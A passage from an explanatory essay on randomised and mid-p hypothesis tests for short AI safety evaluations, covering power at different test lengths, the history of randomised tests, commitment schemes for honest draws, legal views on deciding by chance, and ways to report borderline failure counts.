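Under a 5% ceiling, a pure rule on 17 items is much weaker than one on 16. Randomised rules remove this anomaly:

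| Items | Power of the pure rule | Power of the randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 17 | 45.1% | 68.9% |
| 20 | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| 22 | 66.8% | 73.6% |
| 28 | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| 29 | 71.6% | 84.3% |

A 16-item rule of size 5% can be applied to 17 items by ignoring the last one, so the most powerful 17-item rule of that size is at least as powerful.

The draw adds the most power at test lengths where the pure rule leaves the most of its error allowance unused. It adds almost 24 percentage points at 17 items, but only about a tenth of a point at 28 items, which is one of the efficient lengths. An evaluator who can choose such a length can therefore get nearly all the benefit without a draw.

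### The same rule for every unacceptable rate

The lemma compares two exact failure rates, 5% and 20%, but an evaluator rarely has a firm reason to choose 20% over 15% or 30%. For a count of independent items, the choice of *p*₁ turns out not to affect the rule. The likelihood ratio of *k* failures in *n* items is

L(k) = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each additional failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by *p*₁(1 − *p*₀) / (*p*₀(1 − *p*₁)), which is greater than 1 whenever *p*₁ is greater than *p*₀. The multiplier is 4.75 when *p*₁ is 20% and 2.11 when it is 10%. In both cases the ratio rises with the number of failures, so the order of the counts is the same. The boundary count and γ depend only on that order, the null probabilities and α, so the evaluator would get a boundary of three failures and a γ of 0.572 for any *p*₁ above 5%.

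Power does depend on *p*₁. The rule raises the alarm on 24.2% of models with a 10% failure rate, 70.6% of those with a 20% rate and 93.4% of those with a 30% rate. No rule of size 5% can achieve higher power in any of these cases. Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful. According to Simon Fraser University, the test keeps this property when the null hypothesis covers every failure rate up to *p*₀, because lower failure rates produce fewer alarms.

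This works only when the alternatives all lie on one side of the null. If the evaluator also wanted to detect models that fail unusually rarely, the best rule for doing so would flag low failure counts, so no single rule would be most powerful in both directions. Neyman and Pearson found the same for the mean of a normal distribution.

### Other ways to break the tie

The random draw is sufficient for maximum power but not necessary. On the boundary, where the likelihood ratio equals *c*, P₁(x) is *c* times P₀(x), so each point of size used there adds *c* points of power. Any way of dividing the boundary outcomes between alarm and no alarm therefore gives the same power, as long as it uses the same total size. In the running example, the chance of an alarm must average 0.572 across the patterns with three failures, but it can differ from one pattern to another.

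A rival test can match the power of φ only if every product in the proof is zero, so it must agree with φ away from the boundary, wherever the ratio differs from *c*. In the running example, every most powerful test of size 5% must therefore fail all models with four or more failures and pass all models with two or fewer.

Habiger and Rudra show two different most powerful tests for the same problem. A tester has five yes-or-no trials, a null success rate of 50%, an alternative of 80% and a target rate of 10%. The usual randomised test rejects the null after five successes and, with probability 0.44, after four. Four successes can occur in five equally probable ways, depending on which trial failed. The second test always rejects if the failure came in the first or last trial, rejects with probability 0.2 if it came in the third, and never rejects if it came in the second or fourth. The rejection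 probabilities for these five cases add up to 2.2 in both tests, so both have a size of 10% and a power of 50.8%.

The second test uses a random draw for only one of the five patterns, because the order of the results decides the other four. The lemma gives no reason to prefer either test.

### What the lemma takes for granted

The evaluator must know the null distribution, because it determines both the boundary count and γ. A wrong null distribution generally gives the wrong tie probability, and the test's size is then no longer 5%.

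The evaluator must also fix α beforehand, and the lemma doesn't determine its value. In the hypothetical group of 990 tolerable models and ten unacceptable ones, replacing the four-failure rule with the randomised rule would produce about 34 more false alarms and catch about one more unacceptable model. No rule with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% is more likely to catch an unacceptable model than the randomised rule, but 5% may not be a sensible limit for that group.

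Without a fixed α, there is no reason for the random draw. Dudley considers a tester who assigns a loss to each kind of error and a prior probability to each hypothesis, and who minimises expected loss. The best rule still compares the likelihood ratio with a cutoff, but the losses and prior probabilities now determine that cutoff. If the ratio equals the cutoff, rejecting and accepting the null have the same expected loss, so a non-randomised rule does as well as any randomised one.

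The lemma assumes that the verdict is either alarm or no alarm. An evaluator who can also call for more testing, as Anthropic did for middling scores on its long virology tasks, faces a different problem. The lemma also maximises only power, so it does not account for whether two models with identical results are treated alike, which is the main source of doubt about acting on the random draw.

The lemma holds for any two distributions, so it does not require the items to be independent. The running example needs independence at an earlier step, to make the null distribution binomial. If the items were dependent, the most powerful test would still rank outcomes by their likelihood ratios, but the probabilities would be different and 0.572 would probably be wrong.

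### How the draw entered the theory

Neyman and Pearson saw a test as a "rule of behaviour" meant to keep errors rare over many uses. They pictured the possible results as points in a space and a test as a region of that space, with the tester rejecting the null hypothesis if the result fell inside the region. They called a region the "best critical region" if it had the lowest type II error rate among all regions with the same type I error rate. They left the investigator to decide how to balance the two kinds of error, and compared this decision to a problem Laplace had studied, how many judges' votes a court should require to convict a prisoner.

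Their proof uses the same idea as the one above. They took the best region and a rival region of equal size and removed the part the two had in common. The two remainders had the same probability under the null, but the best region's remainder had at least as much probability under the alternative. A point is either inside a region or outside it, so the proof has no random draw, and with continuous data they didn't need one.

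One of Neyman and Pearson's examples shows how the lemma improved on the practice of the time. A tester has five measurements from a normal distribution with a known mean and tests whether the standard deviation is larger than supposed, at a type I error rate of 1%. When the true standard deviation is double the supposed one, a test based on the ordinary sample variance misses the difference 49% of the time. A test using the lemma's best critical region, which is based on deviations from the known mean instead of the sample mean, misses it 42% of the time.

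In 1950, K. D. Tocher, W. L. Stevens and Egon Pearson extended the lemma to discrete data. According to Sparks (1958), in *Tests of hypotheses and related problems in 2X2 tables*, Tocher began by giving each possible result a weight of 1 if it lay inside the rejection region and 0 if outside. He interpreted the weight as the probability that the result belonged to the region, and then let it take any value from 0 to 1. He proved that, when results are ranked by likelihood ratio, the most powerful test gives full weight to those at the top, a fractional weight to at most one, and none to the rest. He also proved that equally powerful tests can differ from it only at the boundary ratio.

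Tocher applied this to tables that compare success rates in two groups, where statisticians disagreed about which test to use. R. A. Fisher's exact test was conservative for small groups, and G. A. Barnard had proposed a more elaborate replacement. According to Sparks, Tocher maintained that a slight change to Fisher's test made it better than Barnard's. In Tocher's version, the tester calculates the probability, under the null, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and rejects if it is no more than α. If the probability of a strictly more extreme result is above α, the tester accepts. Otherwise, the tester draws a random number between 0 and 1 to decide. In the running example, a model with three failures requires a random draw because the two probabilities, 7.55% and 1.59%, lie on either side of α.

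Stevens also used a random number, but to construct confidence intervals for a binomial success rate. Kabaila (2013), in *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability*, explains that Stevens's method amounts to adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the observed count. The sum is continuous and preserves the order of different counts, since any sum starting from three failures is lower than any sum starting from four. On this scale, the randomised test in the running example has an ordinary pass mark, and the model fails if the sum is above 3.428.

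Because the sum is continuous, the resulting interval can miss the true rate on each side with exactly the intended probability. Kabaila shows that this interval always lies strictly inside the Clopper-Pearson interval.

*On Questions Raised by the Combination of Tests Based on Discontinuous Distributions* (Pearson, 1950) examines how to combine several tests when the data are discrete. Standard methods for combining *p*-values assume that, under the null, a *p*-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A count can produce such a *p*-value only if a random number is added to it. Habiger and Rudra cite Pearson and Tocher as sources for randomised testing, and describe several recent methods that use randomised *p*-values to test many hypotheses at once.

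For a single test, the random draw has mostly remained a theoretical device. In a 1974 textbook that Kabaila quotes, D. R. Cox and D. V. Hinkley called it "a mathematical artifice".

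## Should an evaluator act on the random draw?

The Neyman-Pearson lemma ranks rules by their power at a given false-alarm rate. It doesn't say that an evaluator whose model has failed three of 20 items should let a random number decide the verdict. That recommendation needs five further premises:

1. The target rate is a binding limit, and any allowance left unused is wasted.
2. The right way to judge a rule is by its error rates over many uses.
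3. The evaluator must give a yes-or-no verdict now.
4. No further evidence is available.
5. The draw is honest, and the people it affects will accept it.

The draw would not happen often. A model with a 5% failure rate fails exactly three items 6% of the time, and a model with a 20% rate does so 21% of the time. In the hypothetical group of 990 tolerable and ten unacceptable models, about 61 would reach the draw and have their verdicts decided by the random number alone.

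### Is unused allowance wasted?

An evaluator who is willing to estimate how common unacceptable models are, and how much more harm a miss does than a false alarm, can use those estimates to choose a rule without setting a target error rate. There is then no error allowance to leave unused.

Suppose tolerable models outnumber unacceptable ones by 99 to 1, as in the hypothetical group, and a miss does *R* times as much harm as a false alarm. After *k* failures, the odds that the model is unacceptable are L(k) to 99, where L(k) is the likelihood ratio. Failing the model therefore does less expected harm than passing it if

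R · L(k) > 99

Three failures have a likelihood ratio of 3.45 and four have a ratio of 16.4. The evaluator should raise the alarm at four failures if *R* is between 6 and 28.7, and at three if it is between 28.7 and 136. The evaluator is indifferent to the random draw only when *R* is exactly 28.7, because passing and failing a model with three failures then do equal expected harm.

The table gives the expected harm across all 1,000 models, counting each false alarm as one unit:

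| Harm of a miss (*R*) | Alarm at 3 | Alarm at 4 | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 57 | 79 |
| 28.7 | 134 | 134 | 134 |
| 50 | 178 | 221 | 196 |

The randomised rule can't have lower expected harm than both of the other rules, because its expected harm is a weighted average of theirs. This is true whatever the prior odds, though different odds would move the point of indifference. If tolerable and unacceptable models were equally common, for example, an alarm at three failures would be better than an alarm at four unless a false alarm did more than 3.45 times as much harm as a miss.

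This is a strong objection to drawing, but it assumes that the evaluator can choose either pass mark. Suppose a contract or a regulator forbids a false-alarm rate above 5%. An evaluator who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm would like to raise the alarm at three failures, but the limit forbids it. The randomised rule is then the best one allowed, with an expected harm of 196 units, compared with 221 without the draw. An evaluator who puts the ratio at 10 should not draw, even though the limit leaves room for more false alarms.

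A fixed budget for alarms can put an evaluator in this position even without a regulator. An institute that screens the 1,000 models might have enough staff to investigate only 57 of them in depth. About 22 models will have four or more failures, which leaves 35 places for the 61 or so models with three. If the institute has no other way to tell those 61 apart, it can fill the 35 places by lot rather than waste them, which gives each model a 57% chance of an investigation.

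The Bayesian calculation gives the same result. A model with three failures has a 3.4% chance of being unacceptable, so using the last place in the budget to investigate one yields 0.034 expected catches. This is true of every model with three failures, so the institute is indifferent about which ones it investigates. The shortage of places makes the value of the last place exactly equal to the expected benefit of investigating one of these models, which would otherwise be a coincidence.

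In practice, the institute could probably tell the 61 models apart. Three failures that each gave away part of a weapon design are worse than three rude replies, and a model with a hundred million users should get a place before one with a thousand. A lottery makes sense only among models that are still tied after such comparisons. The budget argument also depends on spreading alarms across many models, so it doesn't apply to a developer deciding whether to release just one.

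Some evaluators may refuse to estimate how common unacceptable models are, and instead try to minimise the larger of the two error rates. Randomising can help them. With 20 items, the best non-randomised rule by this standard raises an alarm at three or more failures, and its larger error rate is its miss rate, 20.6%. Also raising an alarm 40% of the time at two failures brings both error rates to 15.1%. But this rule randomises at two failures, and its false-alarm rate is three times the target. The result therefore supports randomising in general, but not randomising at three failures with a probability of 0.572.

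### Are long-run error rates enough?

In his textbook *Principles of Uncertainty* (2011), the statistician Joseph Kadane described a test that uses no data. The tester flips a biased coin that lands tails 5% of the time and rejects the null hypothesis on tails. This rejects a true null exactly 5% of the time, so Kadane called it a valid test at the 5% level. He also called it "nonsense allowed by the rules of significance testing".

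Used as a safety evaluation, Kadane's coin would have the same size as the randomised rule, and the evaluator wouldn't need to run the model. By the Neyman-Pearson criterion, the coin is a poor test because its power is only 5%. It flags unacceptable models no more often than tolerable ones, while the randomised rule flags 70.6% of models with a 20% failure rate. The coin shows that hitting the target false-alarm rate isn't enough to make a test good, but it doesn't show that every rule with a random element is nonsense.

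The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks this answer concedes too much. In *Return to the comedy hour on significance tests* (2012), a post on her blog Error Statistics, she argues that the coin is not a significance test, because a result counts against a hypothesis only if it runs counter to what the hypothesis predicts, and a hypothesis about a medical treatment predicts nothing about a coin. An earlier post on the blog, *Getting It Right But for the Wrong Reason* (2011), addressed readers who had defended the coin as a legitimate but useless test. A commenter on that post, Carlos, asked whether randomised tests for discrete data aren't silly too if the coin is silly.

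Mayo's criterion suggests a mixed answer. A tolerable model has only a 7.55% chance of failing three or more items, so three failures are some evidence against the null hypothesis, but the random number adds none. Among models with exactly three failures, the randomised rule rejects at random, as Kadane's coin does, but with a probability of 57.2% instead of 5%. The evidence is the same three failures whether the draw leads to an alarm or a pass.

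The long-run rates don't show how often an alarm depends on the random draw. Under the randomised rule, 68% of false alarms on models with a 5% failure rate depend on a draw, compared with 17% of correct alarms on models with a 20% failure rate. An alarm under this rule is also weaker evidence for someone who is told that a model failed but not how many failures it had. Such an alarm is 14 times as probable for an unacceptable model as for a tolerable one, compared with 37 times under the non-randomised rule that alarms at four or more failures.

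A harder case for the long-run view comes from reversing the null hypothesis. Suppose the null is that the model's failure rate is at least 5%, and the evaluator may pass a model at that limit no more than 5% of the time. A model with a 5% failure rate has a 35.8% chance of completing 20 items without a failure. No pure rule can therefore pass any model, whatever its score. The most powerful rule passes a model with a perfect score by lottery, with a probability of

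0.05 / 0.358 = 13.9%

and fails every other model. A model that never does anything wrong would fail this evaluation 86% of the time. Two such models could get identical perfect scores, and one could receive a safety certificate while the other did not.

The chance of passing after a perfect score depends on the number of items:

| Items, all without a failure | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
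| 1 | 5.3% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 38.9% |
| 58 | 97.9% |
| 59 | 100% |

The top row, where the evaluator has no data, corresponds to Kadane's coin. The most powerful test at the 5% level can then only pass 5% of models at random. The test relies less on chance as evidence accumulates, but 20 clean items reduce that reliance only slightly.

For a test of any length, the procedure guarantees that in the long run no more than 5% of models at the limit get a certificate. That may be useful to a body that issues thousands of certificates and cares only about the proportion of bad ones. But most people would assume that a certified model had given better evidence of safety than an uncertified one, and here it hadn't. The main problem is that the test is too short. Twenty items can't establish a failure rate below 5%, but the random draw passes some models anyway.

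The draw is easier to defend when the null is "safe". Three failures are evidence against the model, but a model that passes by the draw would also have passed under a fixed rule that raises the alarm at four. When the null is "unsafe", the draw passes some models whose test results alone could not justify a pass. The draw is therefore hardest to defend in evaluations for severe harms, where "unsafe" is the natural null.

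### Does the verdict have to come now?

Decisions about releasing an AI model usually have more than two outcomes. A developer can release a model to fewer users, add safeguards or put off the decision. An evaluator can call for more testing, as Anthropic did for middling virology scores, or report the tie probability without making the random draw.

More evidence is also often easy to gather. Running another 20 harmful requests through a chatbot takes minutes, and the results would provide information about the model, which a random number can't. The premise is more plausible for a trial in which human specialists write laboratory plans, because recruiting a second group is slow and expensive. It is also plausible for an automated gate that checks hundreds of versions of a model during training and has to pass or stop each one.

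*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows where a draw fits in a design that accepts both premises. One of its cases is a provider that wants to certify that its model's responses rarely violate a safety policy. An AI judge can label responses cheaply but makes mistakes, while human reviewers are accurate but expensive. The provider collects a fixed pool of responses, then sends them one at a time to the AI judge, a human or both. It updates a likelihood ratio after every label and stops as soon as the ratio is decisive in either direction.

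If the pool runs out before the provider reaches a verdict, Ham and colleagues apply the randomised Neyman-Pearson test to the fixed number of labels, with a random draw at the boundary count. They reserve part of the error allowance for this fallback in advance, and the provider chooses between human and AI labels for it before seeing any data. The pool is large enough that the fallback becomes very rare as the error limits get stricter. In simulations, the whole procedure cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only humans or only the AI judge.

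The draw comes at the end of a long process of gathering evidence, which is very different from running 20 items and then drawing at random. It also has little benefit. Ham and colleagues use the randomised test to calculate the smallest number of labels that can meet both error limits. With the rates in the running example, a 5% limit on false alarms and a 20% limit on misses, that number is 26. Without a draw, 26 items give a power of 79.3%, just short of the required 80%, but 27 items are enough. An evaluator who plans ahead can therefore avoid the draw by adding one item.

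### Keeping the draw honest

A model with three failures passes the draw 43% of the time. If its developer can quietly discard a failing result and draw again, up to three draws in total, it passes 81% of the time. The false-alarm rate then falls from 5% to 2.7%, and the power from 70.6% to 62.7%. With unlimited draws, every model with three failures would pass, so the rule would raise an alarm only at four or more failures, and its published error rates would be wrong. An evaluator who wanted to stop a release could likewise discard passing results and redraw until the model failed.

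Re-drawing the random number is easier to hide than most ways of manipulating a test. Rerunning the test items leaves logs and computing bills, but a new random number is free to generate and can't be told apart from the old one. The evaluator therefore has to commit to a single draw in a way that outsiders can check.

The usual tool is a seed, a starting value from which a program always produces the same "random" number. Publishing the seed before the test would prevent re-drawing but cause a different problem. Anyone who knew that the number was going to be 0.8 would know that the model could safely fail three items, and might grade an ambiguous fourth failure leniently. The seed has to be fixed before the test and stay unknown until the count is final. One procedure that does this is:

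1. Before running any items, the evaluator publishes the boundary count, the tie probability and the formula that turns a seed into a verdict.
2. The evaluator and the developer each choose a long random string and publish its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that commits them to the string without revealing it.
3. The evaluator runs and grades the items, then publishes the count.
4. If the count is three, both sides reveal their strings, and anyone can check them against the hashes. The two strings together form the seed.

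Two strings are needed because a single party could try thousands of seeds and commit to one it liked. As long as one side chooses its string at random, the other can't steer the result. The rules must also cover the case where one side refuses to reveal its string after seeing the other's. The simplest rule is to decide the draw against whoever refuses.

Public randomness avoids the exchange of strings. Some services publish fresh random numbers at fixed times, and the evaluator can name in advance a number due to appear after the count is final. Even a public draw needs care. *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) describes a legal challenge to the 1969 draft lottery for the Vietnam War. Officials had drawn birthdays from an urn, and some men with low numbers argued that poor mixing had made dates late in the year more likely to come out early. The judge refused to dismiss the case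 and held that the president's order required probabilities as nearly equal as reasonably possible.

An honest draw has a practical advantage over a pass mark because there is less to gain from disputing a single grade. Graders sometimes disagree about whether a response counts as a failure. With an alarm at four failures, changing one grade can take a model from certain failure to a certain pass. Under the randomised rule, going from four failures to three lowers the chance of an alarm from 100% to 57%, and a second change lowers it to zero.

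### Chance in official decisions

American courts are harsh with judges who decide cases by chance. Samaha recounts a dispute between a father and two grandparents over who would have the children on Christmas Eve. Judge Helen Brown of Michigan found their arguments "equally compelling" and ordered a coin flip. The state's highest court censured her in 2003, in a case that also involved an unrelated charge. New York barred a judge from office after he tossed a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. The disciplinary bodies worried mostly about public confidence. A decision by coin may look as if nobody took it seriously, even when the two sides are equal.

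The law tolerates chance much more outside the courtroom. Samaha found it nearly impossible to locate a case in which a court struck down an official decision because officials had deliberately randomised it. A federal appeals court upheld a lottery for housing construction permits. A Minnesota court let Minneapolis choose 800 people at random from more than 2,000 valid applicants for 20 firefighting jobs, then test those chosen further. But in a 1998 opinion, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor suggested that courts might intervene if a state official flipped a coin to decide on clemency, because the constitutional guarantee of due process offers some protection against arbitrary decisions.

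On this record, a government evaluator's draw might well survive a legal challenge in the United States, particularly if a published rule required it. None of these cases concerned a safety test, though, and a developer that draws on its own model is a private company making its own choice. Samaha's reasons for using lotteries are more useful than the precedents. A lottery is most defensible when several people have equal claims to something scarce that they can't share, as with the building permits, the firefighting jobs and the 35 investigations in the budget example. Passes in a safety evaluation aren't scarce, so if two models both have three failures, the evaluator can pass both or fail both.

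Courts can also break ties without using chance. A plaintiff in an ordinary civil case loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, and a lower court's ruling stands if the appeal judges divide equally. Samaha points out that such rules need their own justification because they favour one side. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator could resolve every borderline count against the model, raising the alarm at three failures and admitting to a false-alarm rate of 7.55%. Someone would have to defend that choice openly, which everyone can avoid by tossing a coin.

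The timing of a random draw seems to affect whether people accept it. Courts that punish judges for deciding cases by coin flip routinely assign cases to judges by lottery. Samaha argues that, because judges differ in ability and ideology, the lottery randomises the outcome of some cases as surely as a coin would. Similarly, according to the blog post *Salvaging Lost Significance via Randomization*, experimenters who happily randomise at the start of a study may balk at doing so at the end, when they are waiting to learn whether their result is significant.

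An evaluator could draw the pass mark at random before the test, which leaves the error rates unchanged. If the draw set the threshold for failing at three failures, the developer of a model with three would be told that it had missed the pass mark. That sounds better than losing a coin toss, even though chance still decided the result. The evaluator would still have to keep the mark secret until grading was complete.

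Research funding offers the best recent evidence on whether people accept a draw after an assessment of merit. Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by lottery among the applications its assessors judge good enough, about 60% of the total. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round, and the scheme will continue until 2028. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%. The academy's chief executive has also reported greater acceptance among rejected applicants, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

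The Austrian Science Fund uses a similar lottery for risky projects that an expert jury has judged fundable. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that an evaluation of the programme by the consultancy Technopolis found that most award holders understood that the draw did not replace scientific assessment. Many interviewees said that ordinary peer review already has a "hidden randomness" from small differences between reviewers and panels, and that a lottery only makes it visible. The award holders had all won, so their approval is weak evidence about how losers feel.

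AI evaluations also contain hidden randomness. A model with a 20% failure rate has a 41% chance of failing three items or fewer, purely because of which items the evaluator happened to choose. Adding a coin flip therefore introduces less arbitrariness than it seems to. But the coin flip, unlike the results on the chosen items, provides no information about the model.

These schemes also differ from safety testing in who bears the risk. Researchers enter a grant lottery voluntarily, and those who lose go without £10,000. If an unacceptable model passes on a random draw, the people it harms may never have heard of the evaluation. The funding evidence is at best a reason to expect developers to accept the draw, and it doesn't settle whether the public would. People would probably be angry if a model caused serious harm and its developer disclosed that it had passed because of a random number.

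### What statisticians do

Geyer calls the theory of randomised tests beautiful and the practice weird. He writes that every statistician with a PhD learns the theory and then never uses it on real data. He objects that two analysts can apply the same best test to the same data and reach opposite conclusions. In the running example, two evaluators who each drew a random number for a model with three failures would disagree 49% of the time.

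Koning (2026), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, also attributes the rarity of such tests to an aversion to randomisation. A random draw makes results harder to replicate, and statisticians are uneasy when something other than the data affects the outcome. The decisive reason, which he calls the "killing blow", is that randomising gains almost nothing in classical problems, because only discrete data require it and the draw seldom happens even then. He prefers to treat the probability of rejection as a measure of evidence, without making the draw.

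Koning's remark applies less to a short safety evaluation than to the problems he has in mind. With 20 items, the draw happens for one unacceptable model in five and raises power by almost 12 percentage points. His remark is more accurate for long tests, and for short tests whose length happens to suit the target rate. The objection about replication applies at every length, although a published seed would let a second analyst reproduce the verdict.

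Randomised tests do have some current uses. Wang (2020), in *Testing with p*-values*, describes randomisation as generally undesirable in testing, but lists it as one way to handle discrete *p*-values, including those from conformal prediction. This is a family of methods that attach error guarantees to a model's individual predictions. A conformal method scores how unusual a new case looks and ranks it among earlier ones. With 30 earlier cases there are 31 possible ranks, so *p*-values come in steps of 3.2% and none equals 5%. The smoothed version uses a random number *U* between 0 and 1 to fill in the steps:

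p = (number of more unusual cases + U × number of equally unusual cases) / 31

The count of cases as unusual as the new one includes the new case itself. If the new case is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the probability that the smoothed *p*-value falls below any target is exactly that target. A system that makes thousands of predictions actually has a long run of draws, and usually nobody is waiting for the result of a particular one.

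In *AICO*, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026) use a randomised test to find which inputs a predictive model relies on. They replace one input, such as a borrower's income, with a neutral value and check whether the prediction gets worse in each test case. If the input is useless, replacing it should worsen no more than half of the predictions. The number of worse predictions is always a whole number, so they use a random draw at the boundary to make the false-alarm rate exactly equal to the target. They applied the method to credit scoring and mortgage data. They note that users can report the whole interval from which the random *p*-value comes.

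With a test set of 10,000 cases, the boundary count would come up only about 0.2% of the time for an input on the edge of usefulness, so the random draw makes the mathematics exact but almost never changes a conclusion. A 20-item safety evaluation would use the draw far more often, and for decisions with much more at stake. None of the developers' pass marks discussed so far includes a random draw.

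## Reporting a borderline result without drawing

Most objections to the randomised test concern the random draw, not the calculation behind it. An evaluator can publish the result of that calculation without drawing a random number. Statisticians have proposed several ways to do this, most of which use some kind of p-value.

### Four p-values from one formula

A p-value is the smallest target rate at which the observed result would raise the alarm. Reporting it lets the reader choose the target. Gibbons and Pratt (1975) thought, in *P-values*, that this was especially useful when the investigator has no good reason to prefer one target to another.

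With a count, the p-value depends on how much of the observed count's own probability it includes. Habiger and Rudra cover the main options with a single formula. For *k* failures,

p(k, u) = P(X > k) + u · P(X = k)

where both probabilities assume a failure rate of *p*₀ and *u* is a number from 0 to 1. In the running example, a model with a 5% failure rate fails more than three items 1.59% of the time and exactly three 5.96% of the time. For three failures, the four p-values are therefore:

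- the ordinary p-value, with *u* = 1, which is 7.55%;
- the randomised p-value, with *u* drawn at random, which falls somewhere between 1.59% and 7.55%;
- the mid-p-value, with *u* = ½, which is 4.57%;
- the fuzzy p-value, with *u* left open, which is the whole interval from 1.59% to 7.55%.

The same formula gives these values for the neighbouring counts:

| Failures in 20 items | Ordinary p-value | Mid-p-value | Fuzzy p-value |
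|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.4% | 17.0% | 7.55% to 26.4% |
| 3 | 7.55% | 4.57% | 1.59% to 7.55% |
| 4 | 1.59% | 0.92% | 0.26% to 1.59% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 0.15% | 0.03% to 0.26% |

The fuzzy intervals meet end to end, so a target of 5% lies inside only one of them, the interval for three failures. At every other count, all four p-values lead to the same verdict. At three failures, the model passes under the ordinary p-value and fails under the mid-p-value. The randomised p-value is at most 5% when *u* is at most 0.572, so it gives the same rule as the randomised test.

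### The true size of the mid-p rule

An evaluator who fails a model whenever the mid-p-value is at most 5% will fail every model with three or more failures. The true size of that rule is 7.55%, about one and a half times the target. The mid-p-value for three failures, 4.57%, is the midpoint between the chance of three or more failures and the chance of four or more, not the probability of any result. Armitage and Berry, in *Mid-P Values and CI's based on them*, also warn that a mid-p-value is not the probability of getting a significant result by chance.

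Gibbons and Pratt explain that the mid-p rule instead gives the attainable error rate nearest to the target, whether above or below. Here 7.55% is 2.55 points too high and 1.59% is 3.41 points too low, so the rule gives 7.55%. This amounts to rounding the randomised test's tie probability, γ, to 0 or 1. The mid-p rule always raises the alarm at the boundary count if γ is at least one half, and never does if γ is smaller.

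Rounding sometimes works very well. With 17 items, the mid-p rule has a size of 5.03% and a power of 69.0%, compared with 45.1% for the conservative rule. But rounding doesn't remove the sawtooth. Going from 20 items to 21 raises the mid-p rule's alarm threshold from three failures to four, which cuts the size from 7.55% to 1.89% and the power from 79.4% to 63.0%. In *Reducing Conservatism of Exact Small-Sample Methods of Inference for Discrete Data*, Agresti and Gottard (2006) plotted the size for tests of 5 to 200 items with a null rate of 50%. The ordinary rule was markedly conservative in short tests and somewhat conservative even in fairly long ones, while the mid-p rule's size fluctuated around the target.

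The size of a mid-p rule is at most twice the target. The mid-p-value of a count is the average of two tail probabilities, and the larger one is the rule's size if that count is the lowest that raises the alarm. If the average is at most 5%, the larger is at most 10%. Wang notes that doubling a mid-p-value therefore gives a valid p-value, but this doesn't help with a single test. Doubling 4.57% gives 9.14%, which is weaker evidence than the ordinary p-value of 7.55%.

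The size comes close to this limit when the null is "unsafe" and the evaluator certifies only models with no failures. Certifying a failure rate below 5% requires 59 items without a failure under the ordinary rule. The mid-p rule requires only 45, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 5% passes all 45 items 9.9% of the time, and half of that is just under 5%. An evaluator who used the mid-p-value would therefore certify such a model almost twice as often as the target allows.

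### Why statisticians accept it anyway

H. O. Lancaster proposed the mid-p-value in 1949. According to Agresti and Gottard, he wanted a number that investigators could easily combine across independent samples. Ordinary p-values from count data are badly suited to this. For a model exactly at the tolerable rate, the ordinary p-value would average 50% if its null distribution were continuous. With 20 items it averages 65.5%, so combining such p-values makes a model look safer than it is. The mid-p-value for the same model averages exactly 50%.

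Suppose a model fails two items in each of ten independent 20-item suites. No single suite raises the alarm, but ten such results together are suspicious. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, prove that if *n* independent mid-p-values have an average of ½ − *t*, the probability of an average that low under the null is at most exp(−6*nt*²). The ten mid-p-values are each 17.0%, and the bound is 0.14%. The same bound applied to the ordinary p-values of 26.4% gives 3.6%. (If all the suites have the same tolerable rate, it is simpler to add up the failures and run one test on 200 items. The formula is more useful when the rates differ.)

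Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues tried several ways of combining p-values on records from a network of about 18,000 computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a security team had staged an attack. They gave each computer a p-value for every other computer it had not contacted on the first day, based on how soon it later made contact. Most of these pairs never connected and had an ordinary p-value of 1. When the researchers combined the ordinary p-values by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms, the busiest of the four attacking computers tied for 8,118th most suspicious. With mid-p-values, it ranked second, but the other three attackers ranked only between 384th and 1,079th.

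There is also a sense in which the mid-p-value keeps false alarms under control. For a model exactly at the tolerable rate, the randomised p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The mid-p-value replaces each interval of possible randomised values with its midpoint, which leaves the average unchanged and makes the values less spread out. Statisticians express this by saying that the mid-p-value lies below a uniform random number *U* in the convex order, which means that

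E[h(mid-p)] ≤ E[h(U)]

for every convex function *h*, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl.

Taking *h*(*x*) to be *t* − *x* below some limit *t* and zero above it guarantees that the rule's false-alarm rate, averaged over all targets from zero to *t*, is no higher than the average target. In the running example, the average false-alarm rate for targets between zero and 10% is 4.7%, compared with an average target of 5%. The rate still exceeds some individual targets and falls well below others. It is 7.55% at a target of 5%, but 1.59% at a target of 4%.

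This guarantee is of little use to an evaluator with one test and one target, who would know in advance that the rate was 7.55%. It is more useful to an institute that runs hundreds of evaluations of different lengths, because the overshoots and undershoots will partly cancel. Agresti calls the mid-p-value "a sensible compromise" and defends it by a similar standard. He suggests that 95% confidence intervals may be good enough if they cover the true value at least 95% of the time on average and coverage rarely falls more than about two points short. If the same tolerance applied to false alarms, the running example would exceed it by about half a point.

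Armitage and Berry cite G. A. Barnard's recommendation to quote both the ordinary p-value and the mid-p-value. Barnard considered the ordinary p-value right for judging the data alone, and the mid-p-value right for combining them with other evidence. Armitage and Berry would emphasise the mid-p-value, since investigators rarely rely on a single study. But when a release decision rests on one evaluation alone, the evaluator should put the ordinary p-value, 7.55%, first.

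### Publishing the chance of an alarm

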